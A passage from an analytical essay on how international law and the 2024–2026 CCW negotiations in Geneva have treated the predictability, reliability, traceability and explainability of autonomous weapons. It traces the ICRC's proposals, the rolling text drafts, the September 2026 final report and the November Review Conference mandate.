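The most difficult objection is that a less predictable weapon might kill fewer civilians. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* describes a hypothetical enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians among the staff. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone inside. An armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol. The paper argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too. The attacker may have to use the drone, because the law requires feasible steps to reduce civilian harm.

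But this drone is inaccurate rather than unpredictable. The commander knows what mistakes it makes and roughly how many people they will kill, so the ICRC's first ban might well not apply. The drone would fall under the separate ban on targeting people.

The ICRC's proposal would be harder to defend if an army had to choose between two weapons. The first kills ten civilians in every attack. The second kills none in 95 attacks out of 100 and 60 in each of the other five, for an average of three. An army that rejected the second weapon because of its occasional disasters would kill 1,000 civilians over 100 attacks instead of 300.

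The comparison works only if somebody knows that the second weapon's disasters happen in five of 100 attacks. That weapon does less harm on average as long as they happen in fewer than one attack in six. If they happened in 30% of attacks, it would kill 18 civilians on average. An army that has tested the weapon only in other conditions may not know whether the true share is 5% or 30%, in which case it can't claim that the weapon is safer. The humanitarian argument for the weapon therefore depends on being able to predict its average harm in the place where it will be used.

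The ICRC goes further and doubts that commanders could reasonably anticipate the effects of complex, learning swarms if they knew only the probabilities of those effects. Yet commanders already rely on probabilities for ordinary bombs, which sometimes miss or fail to explode. It would be more reasonable to ask whether the probabilities come from realistic tests, and whether the worst likely outcome would be lawful. A weapon with good average results could then still be unacceptable because one strike in 20 would foreseeably kill 60 people.

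American papers on the benefits of autonomy do not really defend unpredictable weapons either. The United States, in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), listed five ways to reduce civilian harm:

- mechanisms that make munitions destroy or disable themselves
- software that helps commanders notice civilians
- better estimates of an attack's effects
- more accurate targeting
- less need for soldiers to return fire immediately

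Many of its examples are not autonomous weapons by the ICRC's definition, such as video analysis software or missiles that guide themselves to a target an operator has chosen. The closest to one is C-RAM, which the United States calls a defensive autonomous weapon, although an operator checks each target. C-RAM gives soldiers more time to decide how to respond to an attack, and it protects people because it fires at a narrow class of objects in a fairly predictable way.

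### Limits on the remaining weapons

Even with a predictable autonomous weapon, the user is uncertain which particular target it will strike and who will be nearby. The ICRC therefore wants to limit what these weapons can target, where and for how long they operate, how many strikes they make, and the situations in which armies use them.

The limit on targets would allow only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. These are nearly always military, whereas a bus is a lawful target only while it is serving a military purpose. If a bus takes soldiers to the front in the morning and children to school in the afternoon, a target profile for it will be right for only part of the day. This limit would also have ruled out the attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, even if the drone behaved predictably.

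Limits on area and duration reduce the chance that something changes after activation. Suppose civilian vehicles that resemble the target enter each square kilometre once every 100 hours on average. The expected number that the weapon could encounter is:

0.01 × area in square kilometres × hours active

On average, a weapon that searches one square kilometre for half an hour would encounter one such vehicle every 200 missions, while a weapon that searches 100 square kilometres for ten hours would encounter ten per mission. Capping the number of strikes limits how much harm the weapon can do if the commander's forecast is wrong.

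The ICRC would also confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects, such as open sea far from shipping lanes or a fenced military site. This protects civilians from being mistaken for targets and from being harmed in attacks on real ones. Users would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time, which helps them meet their duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Where this is not feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

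Inspectors and commanders can check most of these limits more easily than "sufficient" predictability. But the limits also prohibit some attacks that are lawful now, such as attacks on a lorry full of ammunition, or attacks that cause some civilian harm but not an excessive amount. Bruun and colleagues found that most experts thought military objectives by nature posed fewer problems, but that governments did not agree on banning autonomous attacks on everything else.

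### Weapons that target people

The ICRC treats weapons aimed at people separately because greater predictability would not remove its objections to them. A drone that reliably attacked every person in a trench would be predictable but would also kill soldiers who were surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Soldiers can become protected from attack within seconds, unlike tanks, which usually remain lawful targets for hours.

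Protected people are also hard to describe in a target profile. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle may look like one about to raise it. Even a white flag has no single agreed meaning. Belgium and France, among others, treat it as a sign of surrender, but Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and whether they are doing so can depend on their intentions. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who steals weapons from a base to help the enemy may be a lawful target, while one who steals them for personal gain is not.

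*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that the law protects soldiers who clearly surrender, and that machines can recognise gestures such as raised hands. The legal standard also depends on the information reasonably available to the attacker, so a pilot in a fast aircraft is not expected to notice every wounded soldier. This is a serious answer, but it applies better to some weapons than others. A small drone hovering a few metres from a soldier can gather much more information than the pilot, so its user has less excuse for missing a surrender.

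*Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), from the American think tank CNAS, raises the related objection that bans based on today's technology make little sense because technology may improve. The ban on unpredictable weapons largely avoids this problem, since a weapon that became predictable enough would no longer fall under it. The ban on targeting people would remain, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks governments to add it to the Geneva draft.

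Better sensors could weaken the legal case for that ban, but the ICRC also makes an ethical case that would apply even to a machine that never misidentified anyone. It argues that killing people because they match a profile reduces human life to sensor data and removes the chance that a soldier will show mercy when the law would allow them to shoot.

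## How the Geneva negotiations have worded the requirement

The CCW, the UN treaty that produced the 1996 limits on mines, has also hosted the main international talks on autonomous weapons. Its members agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings of experts, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has met since 2017. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so a requirement that weapons be predictable can enter an agreed text only in words that all of them, including Russia and the United States, will accept. Negotiators have added and removed the word "predictable" more than once.

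### Principles and draft articles, 2019 to 2023

The group's first agreed result was a list of eleven guiding principles, which the convention's members endorsed in November 2019. Under these principles, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and risk assessment should be part of design, testing and deployment. None of the principles requires a weapon to be predictable or reliable. The group's 2019 report mentions predictability and reliability only in a list of characteristics that governments might study, alongside a weapon's ability to adapt itself and a person's ability to intervene.

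A paper by Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, traces how predictability turned from a technical description into a proposed standard, according to Legal Theory Blog's summary, *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Geneva group repeatedly considered requiring weapons to be "adequately predictable" but never agreed on it. Liivoja also finds that national policies on military AI largely avoid the term, so negotiators had few domestic rules to copy.

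In March 2023 the United States, together with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom, proposed draft articles that took a different approach. Users would have to be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects as far as distinction and proportionality required in the circumstances. How accurately users must predict those effects therefore depends on the setting. For example, they can predict the effects of a ship's defensive gun much less accurately on the open sea than in port and still meet the requirement.

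The draft articles define how predictable a weapon must be by referring to law that contains no figure, so a government that considers its weapons lawful can conclude that they are also predictable enough.

The group's 2023 report, adopted by consensus in May, set no standard of predictability either. The group concluded that armies must not use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with IHL, and that governments should, when necessary, limit any autonomous weapon's targets, the time and area in which it operates, and the scale of its operation. These limits make the weapon's effects easier to foresee without anyone having to define "predictable", which probably helped governments agree on them.

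*Convergences in state positions on human control* (2023), a survey by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, found much common ground in what governments had told the Geneva group about predictability, understandability, and limits on time and area. The survey shows that these ideas were popular among the governments that spoke about them, but the positions of the few that disagree matter more because the group decides by consensus.

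### The rolling text

From 2024 to 2026 the group had a new task, which was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The elements are possible contents, and the instrument could be anything from a treaty to a political declaration. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, combined governments' proposals in a single draft, the rolling text. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a version from November 2024 and revisions of all or part of it in March, May and September 2025. The wording on predictability changed as follows:

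| Text | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Guiding principles, 2019 | Assess and reduce risks |
| GGE report, 2023 | Limit targets, time, area and scale when necessary |
| Rolling text, early 2025 | Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability |
| Rolling text, December 2025 | Effects that users can adequately anticipate and control |
| Draft final report, July 2026 | The four terms restored |
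| Revised draft, 3 September 2026 | The disputed terms, with explanations |
| Final report, September 2026 | Use and anticipated effects that people can understand |

The December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". It replaced the four terms with a requirement that effects could be "adequately anticipated and controlled", which is close to the wording of the 2023 draft articles.

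This version would have required less of developers. Suppose trials show that a munition hits one to three wrong vehicles in every 100 attacks, and the army will use it only in a desert without civilians. The commander can anticipate and control its effects quite well, even if the munition keeps no record of its choices and nobody knows which features of a vehicle it responds to. Under the early 2025 drafts, which also named traceability and explainability, a reviewer would have had grounds to object to both gaps.

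In January 2026 the Chair explained his changes online to observers (non-member states, international organisations and campaign groups). Observers can argue for wording in these talks but cannot block a text. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports that participants objected to the loss of the earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability.

The argument continued among governments at the March session. According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, some delegations opposed concepts that existing IHL does not contain, especially human control over weapons. Pakistan replied that governments should ask whether a safeguard addresses present-day problems, not whether an older treaty mentions it. The ICRC wanted the text to restate existing law, clarify how it applies to autonomous weapons, and add specific measures. Stop Killer Robots argued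 that people can adequately understand a weapon's effects only if the weapon has the four properties that the December text dropped.

The United States wanted to replace "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care". Many delegations rejected this as too weak to protect civilians. Good faith mainly tests whether a commander is honest, and a commander can honestly trust a weapon that nobody understands. A commander exercising "care" would look at the test results first, but the phrase does not require those results to be good enough to predict how the weapon will behave.

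The Chair circulated another rolling text on 5 June and a draft of the group's final report on 7 July. Paragraph 39(c) of the July draft restored the four terms. In its August working paper, the ICRC welcomed the draft and said it captured much of the substance of three years of discussion. According to an accompanying ICRC (2026) article, the organisation wanted governments to keep all the existing elements. It also wanted any future treaty to ban weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature.

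### The dispute of September 2026

By the group's last session, held from 31 August to 4 September, the Chair had removed the qualifier "adequately" from the restored requirement. Delegations disagreed about both its removal and the four terms. The United Nations publishes automatic transcripts of such meetings, but they are not official records.

Pakistan defended all four terms, arguing that each covered something different. If a drone hits a farmer's lorry, reliability concerns how often it made such mistakes in trials, and predictability concerns whether the commander could have expected one on that particular road. Explainability concerns why the software mistook the lorry for a missile launcher, and traceability concerns whether investigators can recover the image, settings and software version that led to the attack. A weapon can do well on any one of these and badly on the others,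 so negotiators remove a separate check each time they delete a term.

Other delegations supported the terms for similar reasons. One welcomed predictability, explainability and traceability because they gave people the understanding they needed for meaningful control (United Nations transcript). Another listed reliability, predictability and traceability among the provisions it most wanted to preserve (United Nations transcript).

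Türkiye, Australia and Singapore wanted a qualifier back. They had a good case, because no weapon is perfectly predictable, as even the ICRC accepts. An unqualified rule, read literally, would ban every autonomous weapon, including ship-defence guns that almost nobody wants to ban. In practice, each government would read "adequately" into the rule and interpret it in its own way. But restoring a qualifier would leave the standard just as open unless the text also specified what counts as adequate, and for whom.

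Russia and the United Arab Emirates objected that the terms had no agreed meaning. This is partly true, since the ICRC and UNIDIR divide up predictability differently, and Liivoja finds the concept hard to separate from reliability, traceability and explainability. However, governments can write definitions, as they did for many technical terms in the mine protocol.

The United States objected more fundamentally, denying that governments have any abstract duty to understand a weapon. It proposed reliability testing tied to IHL instead. In its view, the law requires attacks to comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions, and if trials show that a weapon's attacks do comply, the army does not also need to understand how the weapon's software works.

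A test record can nearly take the place of understanding how a weapon works where conditions stay much the same, but not where they change. Suppose a munition passes all its trials in summer and the army wants to use it in snow. If engineers know that its software relies on engine heat, they can predict that a cold background will help it and that it may miss parked vehicles. If they know only the pass rate, they have to repeat the trials or guess. An army at war will often not have time for new trials, so the American offer would work best with a rule against using weapons outside the conditions in which they were tested.

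The United States accepts much of the substance in its domestic policy. The Pentagon's AI principles, which its directive on autonomous weapons incorporates, include "traceable" and "reliable". In Geneva, the United States therefore objected less to these properties than to an international text that might turn them into duties.

The United Kingdom preferred "explainability" to "traceable". The choice would matter to engineers because the two properties are hard to achieve for different reasons. Traceability mostly requires a recorder, but a drone that explodes on its target usually destroys its memory, and jamming can prevent it from transmitting its records beforehand. Explainability does not depend on recovering the drone's memory, but nobody yet knows how to explain every decision of a large image-recognition model.

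On the morning of 3 September the Chair presented a revised draft in which he tried to settle the dispute. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the transcript of that meeting, records him acknowledging that some delegations did not regard the words in paragraph 39 as agreed terms of IHL or as having a shared interpretation. But the paragraph was very important to many others, so he kept it and added an explanation of what the concepts meant and required in this context.

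He also made what he called a small amendment. The previous draft had required governments to ensure an understanding of the weapon. The new draft required them to ensure that people could understand it, since nobody can guarantee that another person understands something.

None of the first eleven delegations to respond rejected the draft. South Korea, France and Canada were ready to accept it as it stood, and Australia and Japan broadly supported it. Switzerland considered it the minimum basis for moving forward and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. Brazil also considered further weakening unacceptable.

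On 4 September the Chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline while its official date stays the same, and told delegations to return at 7.30 that evening. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the talks ended in the early hours of 5 September. The official adoption date of the session's report is 4 September.

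### What survived in the final report

The final report, document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, does not contain the terms predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch found that references to them had been removed, and blames changes that certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on. The Chair had written explanations of the terms in response to the complaint that they were undefined, but the terms were still left out.

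The Chair presented the report to governments the following week. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances.

This requirement keeps more of the idea of predictability than the deletions suggest. Understanding a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances is close to what UNIDIR calls operational predictability, and to the ICRC's broad sense of predictability. A commander who knows how a munition behaves in an empty desert, but not how it will behave on a busy road, lacks that understanding for the road. Supporters of the four terms can reasonably argue that nobody can meet the requirement without evidence about reliability.

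The surviving requirement is also weaker because it uses "can understand" rather than "understands". A munition might meet it because its developers can explain its behaviour, even if the soldier who launches it has never heard the explanation. To protect civilians, the rule would have to specify that the people who plan and decide on the attack must be able to understand the munition.

During the talks, one delegation, quoted in a United Nations transcript, wanted to keep the word "anticipated" in a nearby paragraph because IHL judges attackers by what they could expect beforehand and does not demand perfect prediction. That is a fair description of the law, but the requirement works only if "anticipated" covers what a reasonable and informed person would have anticipated. If it meant whatever the commander happened to expect, a commander who expected the weapon to hit only missile launchers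 would have understood all the anticipated effects, and the requirement would not cover a strike on a school bus.

Traceability has no obvious replacement. The report contains measures on responsibility and accountability, and investigators will need records to apply them. But a government could still adopt a weapon that keeps no records and argue that the requirement on understanding does not forbid it.

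The negotiators made other cuts that affect predictability. Human Rights Watch reports that they removed the references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and narrowed the text from all international law to IHL alone. The reference to design and development matters because much of a weapon's predictability is fixed before it reaches the army. A commander can reduce the search area on the day of an attack but cannot add a recorder to a drone that lacks one, or find out which pictures its developers trained it on.

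Some of these cuts began before the last night. In his draft of 3 September, the Chair deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other things. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties, so he left the matter to future negotiations.

Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. It still supported the report, as did Switzerland and Brazil, despite their warnings about further deletions. The consensus rule helps explain their support. A government that wants an agreed text has little power over one that would be content with none, and if the group had failed to agree that night, three years of work would have produced no agreed elements.

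The American proposal on good faith did not prevail either. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text affirms the need for human control and judgement. The Chair and Türkiye both described the agreed phrase as control and human judgement, which attaches the word "human" to judgement rather than to control. If that is the phrase, it may have allowed the United States to accept "control".

### The rules around the requirement

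Several other rules in the 2026 drafts would limit unpredictable weapons more directly than the paragraph on understanding. Which weapons they cover depends first on how autonomous weapons are defined. A United Nations transcript of 4 September records the understanding that the Chair read out before the group adopted the definition. The definition covers a weapon because of what it can do, regardless of its main function or what its designers intended. The group had considered definitions based on purpose but did not adopt them.

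This is broader than the American directive, which also considers how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon. A drone that can either obey a pilot or select and attack targets by itself would count as an autonomous weapon in Geneva even if the army always planned to use a pilot. The Chair's reading matches the directive on groups of targets, as both treat a particular formation as a target that people have chosen but do not treat a type of target that way.

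The main prohibition in the drafts bars armies from using an autonomous weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. A treaty with this wording would explicitly state the duty to anticipate effects that the ICRC infers from existing law. It would still be narrower than the ICRC's proposal, because an army that could predict a weapon's effects from test results would not also have to explain them.

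Limits on targets, area and duration, which date from the 2023 report, are easier to check than any of the disputed adjectives. But the report called for them only "when necessary" and left each government to judge when that was, whereas the ICRC would make them compulsory.

Several delegations wanted the wording on testing to refer explicitly to realistic simulation. One argued that, because of algorithmic bias and the limitations of the software, weapons must be tested in conditions as unpredictable as real combat. It was also willing to accept an ICRC suggestion to add representativeness. A test can be realistic without being representative. In the Norwegian trial of the M85 bomblet, soldiers fired real shells from real guns, but the trial did not represent the conditions of the war in Lebanon. A representative test of recognition software also needs roughly the same ratio of harmless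 lorries to targets as the weapon will meet in war.

The drafts also dealt with changes to a weapon after its first legal review. In March, Stop Killer Robots had objected to a rule that covered only "significant" modifications, because that wording would let governments exempt many updates. In September the Chair chose "material" and used it throughout, because he considered words like "substantially" too vague. "Material" is not clearly more precise, and governments could still disagree about whether it covers retraining a recognition model. A definition based on behaviour, such as any change that could alter which objects the weapon attacks, would settle that question.

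Other provisions called for measures against automation bias, unintended bias in the software and "unintended engagements". The last phrase also appears in the American directive and covers accidents like the Patriot shootdowns. The provision would have done little to prevent the strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia if that strike was deliberate, as local officials believe. An intended engagement can still be unlawful, so the provision can only supplement the prohibitions.

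Governments also disagree about how binding the agreed words are. Just before the report was adopted, Türkiye stated for the record that every "must" in the text reflected existing obligations and applied to each state only as far as that state's own obligations went. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, which contains the duty to review new weapons. It also understood the report as allowing a weapon to act by itself within mission limits a person had authorised beforehand, and as not requiring anyone to share source code or training data.

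That last reservation could limit what buyers learn. A country that imports an autonomous drone needs to know which images it was trained on to foresee where it will fail, and the manufacturer may refuse to show them. *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026), a Dutch study of the group's report, finds that the report places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous systems. The study recommends continuous legal review of materially modified weapons, stronger technical standards, and a formal way for industry and independent experts to contribute to future rules. Technical standards could be especially useful because they can specify what a manufacturer must record and disclose in far more detail than 128 governments are likely to agree on.

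### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group's report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, due to meet in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. It recommended that governments endorse the elements, without prejudice to the result of future discussions, and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The first recommendation leaves supporters of the four terms free to propose them again.

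The main question at the conference was whether to begin negotiating a treaty, and support for doing so had grown quickly during the year. Varella counted just over 40 states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the rolling text when the March session began and more than 70 when it ended. By September Human Rights Watch put the number at 76, including 70 members of the convention, or about 55% of its membership. Halfway through the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher figure. These totals are not strictly comparable, because a government can want a binding instrument without wanting to start from the rolling text.

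Russia had already explained its opposition in September. It welcomed the report and wanted the group to continue, but saw no convincing reason for new restrictions or prohibitions, and thought each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control. Austria disagreed, arguing that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would resolve nothing. Türkiye had stated for the record that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument.

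Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes two proposals from October. A group of seven countries from different regions wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol (a treaty attached to the CCW) that same year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador responsible for the subject at the conference, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons at the United Nations in New York, where a majority is enough to pass one.

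On Saturday 21 November, a day after the Geneva conference was due to end, governments agreed on a two-year mandate to elaborate an instrument but left its legal form undecided. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most states favoured a legally binding agreement, while the United States, Russia and other countries that have the technology were reluctant. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to American and Russian opposition.

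The new mandate still goes further than the last one, because the group must now produce an instrument rather than elements that might belong in one. If the instrument is a protocol, it will bind only the states that join it, as with the mine protocol. If it is a political declaration, a government that ignores it will break no law, although other governments and its own parliament can use the text to criticize it.

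The wording on predictability is harder to settle because governments have not decided whether they are writing a treaty or a declaration. They may accept "predictable" and "traceable" in a declaration but refuse the same words in a treaty, so they will hesitate to commit until they know which it is. States that want a strict treaty could also leave the CCW and negotiate among themselves, as states did over cluster munitions in 2007. They could then adopt any wording they liked, but the countries building most of the weapons would probably not take part. Russia has warned that using another forum would be counterproductive.

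Liivoja's advice applies in either setting. He recommends that any future instrument state what predictability requires instead of using the word without defining it. Such a rule could, for example, require the people who decide on an attack to know which objects other than the intended target the weapon has attacked in tests, what the test conditions were, and how conditions on the day of the attack differ. It would not need any of the four words that Russia and the United States rejected.
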